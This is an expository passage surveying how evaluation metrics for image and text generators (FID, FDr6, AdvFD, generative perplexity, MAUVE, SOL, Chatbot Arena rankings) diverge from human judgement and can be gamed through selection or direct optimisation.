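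Newer judges can go out of date as well. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three versions of the same judge, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each version agreed well with people about pictures from generators older than itself, and less and less about those from newer ones. The decline began at a different point for each version, which suggests that it didn't happen simply because recent pictures are harder to judge. Asking the judge a separate question about each element made the decline smaller, but the judge was much stricter than people about actions such as chasing, giving an average score of 31.4% against their 65.0%.

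### How reliable human ratings are

All three annotators gave the same answer for 85.1% of the pictures in the GenEval study, which makes its human scores fairly trustworthy. Otani and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier papers on text-to-image generation and found that 20 used human ratings. Only four of those stated how many ratings each picture received, and none reported how much the raters agreed.

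Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Otani and colleagues asked paid online workers to rate the same 200 pictures with two sets of questions. With typical, general wording, alpha was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for the match with the caption. More specific questions and answer labels raised these values to 0.39 and 0.26.

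The choice of raters mattered even more. Workers selected for their experience and approval rate gave Stable Diffusion's pictures an average of 3.81 out of 5 for realism, while workers with the platform's "Master" status gave them 2.65. This 1.16-point difference is larger than the 0.90-point gap between the best and third-best generators in the main experiment.

Small studies can also rank models in the wrong order by chance. Otani and colleagues say in one place that a stable ranking of their four generators needs more than 100 prompts, and in another that it needs more than 500. Many papers used fewer than 100. Having too few raters per picture caused similar problems, and sometimes made Stable Diffusion seem better than real photographs at matching captions.

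Recent papers report agreement between raters more often, and it is often higher. Three trained raters reached an alpha of 0.72 in *KnowVis* (2026). In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), raters who checked the writing in pictures word by word reached 0.89. Agreement can also vary with the prompts, and *TerraVis* (2026) reports 0.69 for one set but only 0.51 for another. Even high agreement shows only that raters apply a similar standard, and they may all overlook the same fault.

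### What people miss when they see one picture at a time

The less varied version of DiT-XL/2 shows what a realism rating leaves out. Stein and colleagues made it by raising the guidance setting.

| | Normal guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Vendi score per class (15.9 for real photographs) | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| FID | 2.80 | 17.24 |
| Distance with DINOv2 | 79 | 99 |

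The narrower version had the highest error rate of all the ImageNet generators. Each participant saw 100 of its pictures spread over 1,000 classes, and so had almost no chance to notice that pictures of the same class looked alike. The DINOv2 distance got worse but was still the second-best of the 11. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that this distance emphasises fidelity more than variety. They had recommended DINOv2 partly because it agreed with human ratings of realism, so it may share the ratings' weakness.

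A human error rate is also an average over pictures, so like the safety scores of models A and B, it does not show whether the errors are spread evenly or fall on only some of them.

People can judge variety if they see whole sets. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), raters compared sets of pictures from two generators and judged which set varied more in a named attribute, with high agreement. Copying is harder for people to detect because they would have to know the training set.

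### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Researchers can test whether a metric is at fault by keeping the pictures and human ratings the same and changing one part of the metric. If a new feature network removes the disagreement but a new formula does not, as with the bedroom generators, the old network is the likely cause. Individual cases also help, because anyone can recognise an error such as confusing a toothbrush with a bird.

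If the metric and the raters measure different things, separately measuring the property that one of them misses should explain the gap. The Vendi score, which measures diversity, explained it for the strongly guided DiT-XL/2, where the worse FID was justified. Lee and Kim's work on extra sampling steps is similar, because the images really had moved away from the reference set. In such cases, changing the metric to match the ratings would lose useful information.

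Researchers can check a human study by repeating it with other raters, questions or prompts, because a weak study will give different results. They can also mix real pictures in with the generated ones. In Otani and colleagues' screening test, the "Master" workers rated real photographs 1.93 points above Stable Diffusion's pictures for realism, while workers selected only for experience and approval rate put them 0.97 points apart. The second group agreed with each other less and worked faster, so inattention probably explains much of the difference.

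Published results do not always show why a metric and human raters disagree. In Otani and colleagues' main experiment, the generator CogView2 had a better FID than Stable Diffusion (29.6 against 32.2), but people rated Stable Diffusion's pictures as much more realistic (3.09 against 2.19). The ratings covered 1,000 captions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. CogView2's pictures had more visible flaws, which suggests that FID missed them. But the experiment did not measure variety, and part of CogView2's better FID may have come from covering more of the reference set.

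## What happens when a metric becomes the target

A metric's scores for a finished generator can differ from human ratings. Developers also use metrics while building a generator, so the scores influence the thing they are supposed to measure. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Developers can make a metric the target in several ways. They can train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. They can build a generator using a network trained on the same data as the metric's feature network. Since April 2026, they have also had a practical way to train a generator directly on the Fréchet distance.

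### Choosing the best of many versions

The starting weights, the order of the training pictures and the noise added during training are all random, so repeating the same training produces a slightly different generator each time. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained SiT-B/2, a diffusion-style model, 25 times on ImageNet and measured each resulting model's FID ten times, using fresh pictures each time. The models' average FIDs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with only 0.14 for repeated measurements of the same model.

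A developer who trains 25 copies and reports the best one benefits from this spread. The lowest of 25 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.97 standard deviations below the mean. The overall mean was 34.74, so the expected best is

34.74 − 1.97 × 0.44 ≈ 33.9,

close to the 33.75 that the luckiest copy achieved. Fresh pictures from that copy would still score well, because it does differ slightly from the others. The recipe is no better than before, however, and a team that repeats it should expect about 34.7. With SiT-XL/2, the largest model, the luckiest copy needed 1 million training steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. A paper could present that as a method for halving the cost of training.

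Choosing settings by score carries a similar risk. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance separately for each measurement, the average FID fell to 7.4, but 8 of the 25 copies moved at least five places in the ranking. They also compared learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step. Without guidance, the best FID came from the highest rate they tried, even though 3 of 10 training runs of the smallest model broke down at that rate. With tuned guidance, lower, safer rates did best.

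They advise treating FID differences below about 2% as inconclusive and reporting results from several training runs. Their measurements cover only one family of models on ImageNet, so the threshold may differ for other models or datasets.

### Building in the metric's training data

Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator was pretrained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces although its pictures were visibly worse. Researchers still disagree about which other generators gain an unfair FID advantage this way. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) rejects the view that StyleGAN-XL does so on ImageNet, noting that the original finding concerned other datasets. This argument has some merit, since a generator of ImageNet pictures has to learn ImageNet's classes anyway. But the discriminator could still train the generator to match quirks of Inception, the network used to compute FID.

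*Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) checks whether its one-step generator, D2O-F, has such an advantage over an earlier method, SiD, using CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | FID: SiD | FID: D2O-F | CLIP distance: SiD | CLIP distance: D2O-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.52 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Animal faces | 1.62 | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Human faces | 1.55 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
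| CIFAR-10 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The paper concludes that D2O-F's performance does not come from leaked information. The results for ImageNet and animal faces support this, because both FID and the CLIP distance improved. On human faces, however, FID fell by almost half while the CLIP distance stayed the same, which is the pattern leakage would produce. Matching SiD on the CLIP distance is still an achievement, because D2O-F used far fewer training pictures. But the lower FID on human faces is weak evidence that its pictures are better.

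### Training on the Fréchet distance

FID changes smoothly with small changes in the pictures, so in principle a generator can learn by lowering its FID. But a reliable FID needs around 50,000 pictures, and tracing the effect of every weight on that many pictures at each training step would take too much computation. A normal training batch is too small to give usable covariances.

Yang and colleagues solved this by using many pictures for the statistics and few for the learning. Their method, FD-loss, improves a generator that has already been trained:

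1. Compute the mean and covariances of the real pictures' features once. Generate 50,000 pictures to get starting values for the generator.
2. At each step, generate a batch of 1,024 pictures and pass them through the feature network.
3. Blend the batch into a running average: new mean = 0.999 × old mean + 0.001 × batch mean. Do the same for the products of each pair of features, from which the covariances follow.
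4. Compute the Fréchet distance between these running statistics and those of the real pictures.
5. Work out the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the distance. Only the current batch counts here, and the older pictures are treated as fixed.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the distance, and repeat.

Yang and colleagues tested the running average on pMF-B, a small generator that produces a picture in a single step and starts with an FID of 3.31. Training on the statistics of each batch alone worsened its FID to 3.84, while training with the running average improved it to 0.81.

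Larger generators reached an FID of 0.72 in one step. ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are not in the training set, score 1.68 against the same reference. By this measure, the generated pictures are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are, because the generators were trained to reduce exactly the differences that FID measures. Chen's noise pictures score better than real photographs for the same reason.

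FD-loss can also turn a slow generator into a fast one. JiT-L normally takes 50 steps to produce a picture and has an FID of 2.59. When Yang and colleagues ran it in one step, its FID was 292 and the pictures made no sense. After FD-loss training with Inception features, the one-step version had an FID of 0.77.

### Checking with six feature networks

To find out whether the pictures had really improved, Yang and colleagues measured them with other networks. Raw Fréchet distances are on different scales, so they divided each by the distance of the validation photographs. For a feature network φ, generated pictures G, training photographs T and validation photographs V, the ratio is

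FDr(φ) = FD(G, T) ÷ FD(V, T), with both distances computed from φ's features.

Real validation photographs therefore score 1. FDr6 averages this ratio over six networks: Inception-v3, DINOv2, CLIP, ConvNeXt-v2 (another classifier), MAE (trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures) and SigLIP2 (trained, like CLIP, on pictures with text).

The table shows the results of training pMF-B with different networks. None of these versions used CLIP in training, so the CLIP ratio is a held-out metric.

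| Networks used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training with Inception improved FID by about three quarters but FDr6 by a fifth. The ratio for ConvNeXt-v2, which also learned ImageNet's classes, fell by about a third, and the ratio for CLIP fell by a tenth. Training with SigLIP2 more than doubled FID but brought the pictures much closer to real ones as measured with CLIP. Yang and colleagues also found that the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures, and that objects had better structure in versions trained with the newer networks.

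Coverage also seems to have improved. In longer training runs with Inception, pMF-B's Recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and its Precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76. Both ended close to the values for validation photographs, 0.66 and 0.75. The original generator had produced pictures that were too typical, and matching the covariances restored some of the missing variety.

Training JiT with Inception features alone made it worse on the broader measure, FDr6. The smallest version's FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its FDr6 worsened from 15.65 to 22.48, and the two larger versions also got worse on FDr6. JiT had to learn to generate images in one step during the same training, which is harder than improving a generator that already does so, and Inception features alone apparently gave it too little guidance. When Yang and colleagues added SigLIP2 and MAE features, the smallest version's FDr6 fell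 to 5.53.

### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues then asked 17 people to compare grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet class and choose the grid with higher visual fidelity, or declare a tie. They collected 2,929 valid votes. People preferred the trained models to the original ones in all three families of generator. The largest pMF model did best against real photographs. People still preferred the photographs, even though the model's FID was less than half of theirs.

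All the trained models in this study used SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together. The votes show that training on Fréchet distances can improve pictures, but not whether training on Inception alone can. The evidence for Inception alone is the researchers' own impression that the pictures improved, and the modest gains with other networks.

More aggressive training removed even those gains. Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The model reached an IS of 660, compared with 232 for real validation photographs, and an FID of 2.09, better than the original generator's. But its pictures had obvious flaws and unnatural colours, and FDr6 rose to 50.66.

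### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how training on a fixed feature network goes wrong, and named the problem Fréchet hacking. They first searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image from the unchanged pMF-B. The noise was clearly visible, but FID improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps of training with Inception features, the smallest JiT model's Inception ratio improved by 29.4%, but its CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. A developer who watched only FID would have seen steady progress and continued training.

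The proposed remedy is a feature network that keeps changing. The generator still learns from the fixed versions of SigLIP, Inception and MAE, but it must also lower the Fréchet distance measured with an additional network, which starts as a copy of Inception. After every second generator update, training adjusts this network's weights to increase the distance between real and generated pictures. The network therefore tends to pick up differences that the fixed networks miss, which the generator must then correct. A GAN's discriminator has a similar role, but it outputs a single score for each picture instead of a list of features.

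An adjustable network could also increase the distance without finding any new difference. If it multiplied all its features by 10, the Fréchet distance would grow by a factor of 100. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that the real pictures always have the same mean and spread. With one feature, using the same symbols as before, the distance becomes

((μ − m)/σ)² + (1 − s/σ)².

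Multiplying every feature by 10 now changes nothing, because the factor cancels out. Without the rescaling, training was unstable and the smallest JiT model ended with an FID of 10.69.

The table compares this method, AdvFD, with ordinary FD-loss. FDr3 is the average ratio for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, the three networks that neither method used in training.

| Generator | Method | FID | FDr6 | FDr3 |
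|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B (smallest) | FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| JiT-B (smallest) | AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | FD-loss | 0.77 | 3.24 | 5.46 |
| JiT-L | AdvFD | 0.73 | 2.01 | 3.20 |
| pMF-H (largest) | FD-loss | 0.77 | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| pMF-H (largest) | AdvFD | 0.74 | 1.74 | 2.50 |

The improvement depends on the additional network being able to change. When Gao and colleagues froze it, JiT-B's FDr3 was 8.71, slightly worse than with FD-loss alone. Giving FD-loss the same total computing time did not help either (FDr3 was 8.63). FID also got worse in that longer run, from 1.00 to 1.71, so extended training can fail for reasons other than gaming the target.

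AdvFD reduces the problem without removing it. Even at the best FDr3 in the table, 2.50, the generated pictures are two and a half times as far from the training photographs as real validation photographs are. The gains for the pMF models are small, and the tests cover only ImageNet pictures at one size. The evidence is limited to metrics and sample pictures, with no ratings from people. AdvFD also requires more computation during training, though generating pictures takes the same amount as before.

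### How long a metric stays held out

The CLIP ratio revealed the problem in JiT-B's training because CLIP and Inception respond to different things. A held-out network that resembles the training network is a weaker check. Training with SigLIP2 lowered the CLIP ratio more than training with any other single network, perhaps because CLIP and SigLIP2 were both trained on images paired with text. All six ratios use the Fréchet formula, so none of them would detect a difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

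A metric used to evaluate a model also should not be used to choose its settings. Gao and colleagues tried four weights for their additional network on JiT-B, and their main results use the weight with the best FDr3. This can explain only part of the gain, since all four weights gave an FDr3 between 6.03 and 7.34, compared with 8.45 for FD-loss. But the published 6.03 probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

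FDr6 is itself becoming a target. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) computes it every 1,250 updates during training, and also reports a version without ConvNeXt. *FeaTok* (2026) warns against reading small FID gains as better quality, but follows the convention of generating pictures with different settings for FID and FDr6, so its two scores describe different sets of pictures. Training on Fréchet distances is spreading too. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) trains the decoder this way, the part of many generators that turns a compressed code into a picture.

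Yang and colleagues describe FDr6 as more robust than FID but no substitute for human evaluation. They ran their human study partly because a model with a good FDr6 might have exploited this broader metric without producing better images.

### Selection on a chatbot leaderboard

Human votes can become a target as well. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site gives each model a strength π, chosen so that the formula

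probability that model i beats model j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

fits the votes as well as possible. It then converts the strengths to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

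Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is, as with the 25 copies of SiT-B/2. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

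LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It attributes the difference between the identical copies to ordinary noise, since their margins of error overlap. It also rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, because that figure comes from a simulation whose spread the researchers chose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena puts the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in.

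A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate for identical models. If each vote is close to a coin toss, 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would lead by about 14 points at first. But even a few points can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. When the versions really differ, new votes will not remove the winner's lead. LMArena considers that a benefit, because the Arena has helped the company find its best model. Whether that model is also the best for other purposes depends on how well the Arena's prompts and voters represent those purposes.

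Singh and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 7 billion weights on three mixtures of data. They measured it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama-3.1-8B as the opponent. They also tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, as a check.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
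|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the held-out score fell slightly. Companies with more models on the site can collect more of this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. Old prompts are useful because many are repeated, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

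LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a different test from the Arena and uses a model as its judge. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. That correlation describes models in general, though, and a model trained on Arena data could improve more on ArenaHard than with real voters. MMLU is also an imperfect check, since a model can get better at conversation without getting better at multiple-choice questions.

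Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena did agree to label a score "provisional" when a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The label stays until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. This deals with lucky scores, but not with models that have learned to suit the Arena.

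## Comparing distributions of text

Visitors to Chatbot Arena compare two answers at a time, so their votes are a poor measure of how much a model's answers vary. To measure that, an evaluator has to compare whole sets of texts, as FID does with images. Several metrics now do this, but they have many of the same faults as the image metrics.

Most language models give an exact probability for any text, so they seem to have little need for such metrics. Their developers report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token on real text held out from training. Lower perplexity is better. Diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage at once and refine it in steps, usually provide only a bound on the likelihood, as diffusion models for pictures do. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, point out that this bound is looser for some types of model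 than for others, so a better score may only reflect a tighter bound.

### Generative perplexity

Developers of diffusion language models have therefore turned perplexity around. They generate texts and measure how well a fixed second model, usually OpenAI's GPT-2 Large from 2019, predicts them. If G is the generator, R is the second model (the scorer) and each text has L tokens, then

generative perplexity = exp( average over texts x from G of −log R(x) / L ).

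Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split the quantity behind this score into two parts:

average of −log R(x) = H(G) + KL(G ‖ R).

H(G) is the entropy of the generator's output, and the KL divergence measures how far that output's distribution is from the scorer's. In ordinary perplexity, the entropy term is that of real text, which is the same for every model under test. Here it depends on the generator, so a generator can improve its score by becoming less varied. A generator that always produces the scorer's most probable text gets the best possible score.

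Suppose texts are one token long, and the scorer gives three tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A generator that matches these probabilities has a generative perplexity of about 2.83, while one that always produces the first token has a perplexity of 2.

Kornhardt and colleagues tested this with 3,000 real passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They replaced a growing share of the passages with copies of a single one, and generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9. Once all the texts are the same, the score is the perplexity of that one passage, so the copied passage must have been easier to predict than average. A harder passage would have made the score worse, because generative perplexity measures how predictable the texts are and does not penalise repetition across them.

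Researchers usually report token entropy as a safeguard. It measures how varied the tokens are within each text, averaged over all texts, so it is low for a generator that repeats one word. It stayed at about 5.44 throughout the copying test because each copy was a normal, varied passage.

The score is also better for text that resembles the scorer's own. With GPT-2 Large as the scorer, Kornhardt and colleagues obtained 12.5 for text from GPT-2 Small, 11.4 for Medium and 7.5 for Large itself. GPT-2 XL is bigger and more capable than Large, but its text scored worse, at 8.5.

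Franca and Tong also built generators with no training. One outputs the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list, so it produces the same text every time. The table compares it with real text and two trained diffusion models. The last column shows Self-BLEU, which measures how many short phrases the texts in a set share.

| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | Overlap between texts |
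|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.05 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.05 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.55 |
| 400 common tokens in a loop | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.00 |

The loop runs about two and a half times in each text, which probably explains its good score, since GPT-2 can predict the second pass from the first. Some shorter loops scored between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than real text, and their token entropies were in the same range as those of trained models.

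Franca and Tong also tried correcting the score for lost variety, using the entropy of the tokens at each position across all the texts. This removes the reward for identical copies. But another untrained generator, which picks 512 common tokens at random and then repeats them, got a better corrected score than any trained diffusion model.

Generative perplexity is still informative about fluency when nobody is trying to exploit it. Among 12 trained generators, it correlated at 0.90 with the verdicts of Nemotron, a large language model that compared the texts in pairs. But both measures miss repetition across texts. CoBit-M had the best generative perplexity of the 12 and ranked third in Nemotron's comparisons, but last on an average of six metrics that compare generated texts with real ones. Giving CoBit-M more sampling steps lowered its generative perplexity but made its texts more alike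 and further from real text.

### MAUVE

Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced MAUVE in 2021 to compare generated texts with a reference set. It works as follows:

1. Pass every text through GPT-2 Large and keep the list of numbers that the network produces at the last token.
2. Pool the real and generated texts and sort their lists into clusters of similar ones. The usual number of clusters is a tenth of the number of texts in each set.
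3. Work out the share of the real texts (p) and of the generated texts (q) in each cluster. This gives two histograms.
4. Mix the histograms, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and compute exp(−c × KL(q ‖ r)) and exp(−c × KL(p ‖ r)), where c is a constant, such as 5. The first number is low if the generator often produces texts that are rare in the real set. The second is low if it misses texts that are common there.
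5. Repeat this for many values of λ between 0 and 1, plot each pair of numbers as a point, and measure the area under the resulting curve. A perfect score is 1.

MAUVE correctly gives low scores to copies and nonsense. On OpenWebText, Franca and Tong's four untrained generators scored at most 0.010, while the worst trained model scored 0.307. The gap disappeared on a second collection with shorter texts, where the trained model LangFlow scored 0.009.

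Like FID, MAUVE does not show whether a generator is too narrow or too varied. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, used a reference set of news articles, half about world affairs and half about sport. One simulated generator produced only world news, and another covered both topics plus business and technology. The two generators received almost identical MAUVE scores.

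This follows from the formula. If each topic forms one cluster, with λ = 0.5 and c = 5, the two numbers in step 4 are 0.24 and 0.49 for the generator with only world news, and 0.49 and 0.24 for the generator with four topics. One curve is the mirror image of the other, so the areas under them are equal.

MAUVE also depends on sample size. Small samples worsen a model's FID but improve its MAUVE score. MAUVE rises because fewer texts mean coarser clusters, which hide differences between the sets. Franca and Tong computed MAUVE with between 128 and 1,024 texts per set, and every trained generator scored higher with 128. The ranking also changed, and one model, Duo, fell from fourth to eighth as the sample grew. Kornhardt and colleagues found that, with the usual number of clusters, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts.

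Step 1 causes another weakness. In principle the numbers at the last token depend on the whole text, but in practice they depend mostly on its end. When Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens near the beginning of each text with random ones, MAUVE did not detect the damage. An evaluator can instead average the network's numbers over all tokens, but MAUVE was then already close to zero when the researchers inserted a meaningless marker at 10% of positions, so it could not distinguish moderate from severe damage.

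### SOL

The metric that Kornhardt and colleagues proposed in October 2026, sliced optimal transport for language (SOL), keeps the network's numbers for every token. Each text becomes a cloud of points, and a set of texts becomes a set of clouds. Comparing such sets directly would take too much computation, so SOL reduces each cloud to a single number, many times over:

1. Choose a random direction, record how far each point of a cloud lies along it, and sort the results from lowest to highest.
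2. Choose a random curve of weights, multiply the sorted values by it, and average them. Each text now has one number.
3. Sort the numbers for the real texts and those for the generated texts, match them by rank, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat with 1,024 or more directions and as many weight curves, average the results, take the square root, and rescale it to allow for the length of the network's lists.

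If three real texts have the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and the generator produces the text numbered 3 three times, step 3 gives a distance of (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Repetition therefore increases the distance, and SOL rose sharply in the copying test that generative perplexity failed.

Kornhardt and colleagues proved that the exact SOL distance is zero only when two sets of texts are the same, provided the network never gives two different texts the same numbers. FID has no such guarantee, as Chen's noise pictures showed. In practice, evaluators estimate SOL from samples, and two sets of real web pages had a distance of about 2.1, while an ordinary language model scored 22.2. SOL and generative perplexity also ranked some diffusion models differently. LangFlow had a better generative perplexity than LDDM-M (36.9 against 48.2) but was further from real text (30.5 against 24.6).

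The researchers checked SOL against people's judgements by reusing ratings from the original MAUVE study, in which people compared pairs of texts from eight versions of GPT-2. The table shows how closely each metric's ranking matched the human ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Dream is a newer network that processes text in both directions.

| People's criterion | MAUVE with GPT-2 Large | SOL with GPT-2 Large | SOL with Dream |
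|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.952 |
| Interesting | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Sensible | 0.762 | 0.786 | 0.905 |

With the same network, SOL's advantage is slight. For "human-like" and "sensible", it is only 0.024, which is how much this measure changes when two neighbours swap places in a ranking of eight systems. Switching to Dream brought a larger gain on those two criteria. The original collection of texts was incomplete, so the researchers had to generate new ones, and the texts SOL scored were not the ones people had rated. Because people saw texts in pairs, their ratings also cannot confirm that SOL measures variety. The evidence for that comes from the copying test and a similar test with news topics.

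SOL therefore still depends on a feature network, and its values can be compared only when the network is the same. Franca and Tong found the same dependence in other metrics. They combined five networks with four formulas, including MAUVE and the Fréchet distance. For any one network, the four formulas ranked the generators almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.97. But changing the network moved one model from second place to ninth. Stein and colleagues had found the same pattern with images.

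Franca and Tong also devised a metric that needs no network. They fit one compression program to real texts and another to generated ones, then measure how many extra bits each program needs to compress the other's texts. Real texts that compress badly under the generator's program indicate missing variety, and generated texts that compress badly under the program fitted to real texts indicate poor fidelity. Each prediction uses at most two and a half characters of context, so the metric covers spelling and short letter patterns but not meaning.

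### Precision and recall for language models

Le Bronnec and colleagues applied precision and recall, as used for image generators, to text. They generated 4,000 texts per model, converted them into vectors with GPT-2 Large, and applied the nearest-neighbour balls of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues. In the news example, precision and recall distinguished the generator that lacked a topic from the one that added two topics.

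The models they tested date from 2023, so the results for individual models are dated, but one pattern was clear. Models trained to follow instructions or to please human raters had higher precision and lower recall than the versions without this training. Chat models regained some variety when the prompt included several examples of the desired text. Larger models had higher recall. The method has the same sensitivity to outliers that Naeem and colleagues found with pictures. The researchers also checked it using GPT-3.5 instead of human raters.

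An obvious way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At temperature t, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues showed in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) why this often fails to improve recall and can even reduce it. At most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable, but the model gives a tiny probability to each of the thousands of others.

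Suppose 10 acceptable tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and 9,990 unacceptable ones share the remaining 1%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable share to about 68%. The chance that a 20-token sentence contains only acceptable tokens drops from 82% to about 0.05%. The output is more varied, but very little of the added variety occurs in real text. Verine and colleagues suggest training models for recall from the start, then lowering the temperature when a task needs precision.

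### How much of the human range models cover

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, August 2026) measures how many human answers to an open-ended task have a close match among a model's answers. The three tasks were naming uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from each other as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words.

They used a network trained to compare sentences to convert every answer into a list of numbers. They then calculated coverage much as Naeem and colleagues had for pictures, but gave every ball the same radius, the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest human neighbour. A second number, similar to Precision, is the share of model answers inside at least one human answer's ball.

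Even another group of people would not match every human answer. The researchers therefore split the human answers randomly in half, measured how well one half covered the other, and repeated this 50 times. This gives the models a realistic target, which the image metrics of fidelity and coverage often lack. The table shows averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

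| | Uses for a rope | Different words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Coverage, other people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Answers close to a human one, models at 0.3 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| Answers close to a human one, models at 1.0 | 91.7% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| Answers close to a human one, other people | 90.0% | 93.0% | 89.9% |

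The models' answers were closer to typical human answers than other people's were, but they covered much less of the range of human answers, with the largest gap on unusual ones. Raising the temperature increased coverage considerably. The study tested nothing above 1.0, the temperature that leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so this result is compatible with the findings of Verine and colleagues.

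Unlike in the 2024 results, model size made no consistent difference. At a temperature of 1.0, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 covered more than the 32-billion-parameter version on all three tasks, but at 0.3 the larger version did better on uses for a rope. When several models' answers were pooled, each added model helped less than the one before. The pooled answers still covered less than those from a single group of people, even though there were more of them.

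The percentages depend on the size of the balls. With smaller balls, the models averaged between 21% and 36% of the human level, depending on the task, and with larger balls between 60% and 70%. They stayed below the human level in every case.

For fan fiction, part of the gap may come from how the researchers collected the texts. The models wrote complete short stories on request, while the human texts came from an online archive where people publish for other fans. The human passages that one model missed contained more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books. Yang and colleagues accept that the texts' different origins could explain some of this.

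### What a distance between texts reveals about conduct

Two people and two language models checked 600 of the matched pairs in this study. For the rope task, they judged the uses clearly similar in 77% of the pairs that counted as covered. For fan fiction, closeness in the network's numbers was a better guide to a story's theme than to its events. The theme was clearly similar in 52% of covered pairs, and the events were clearly similar in 32%.

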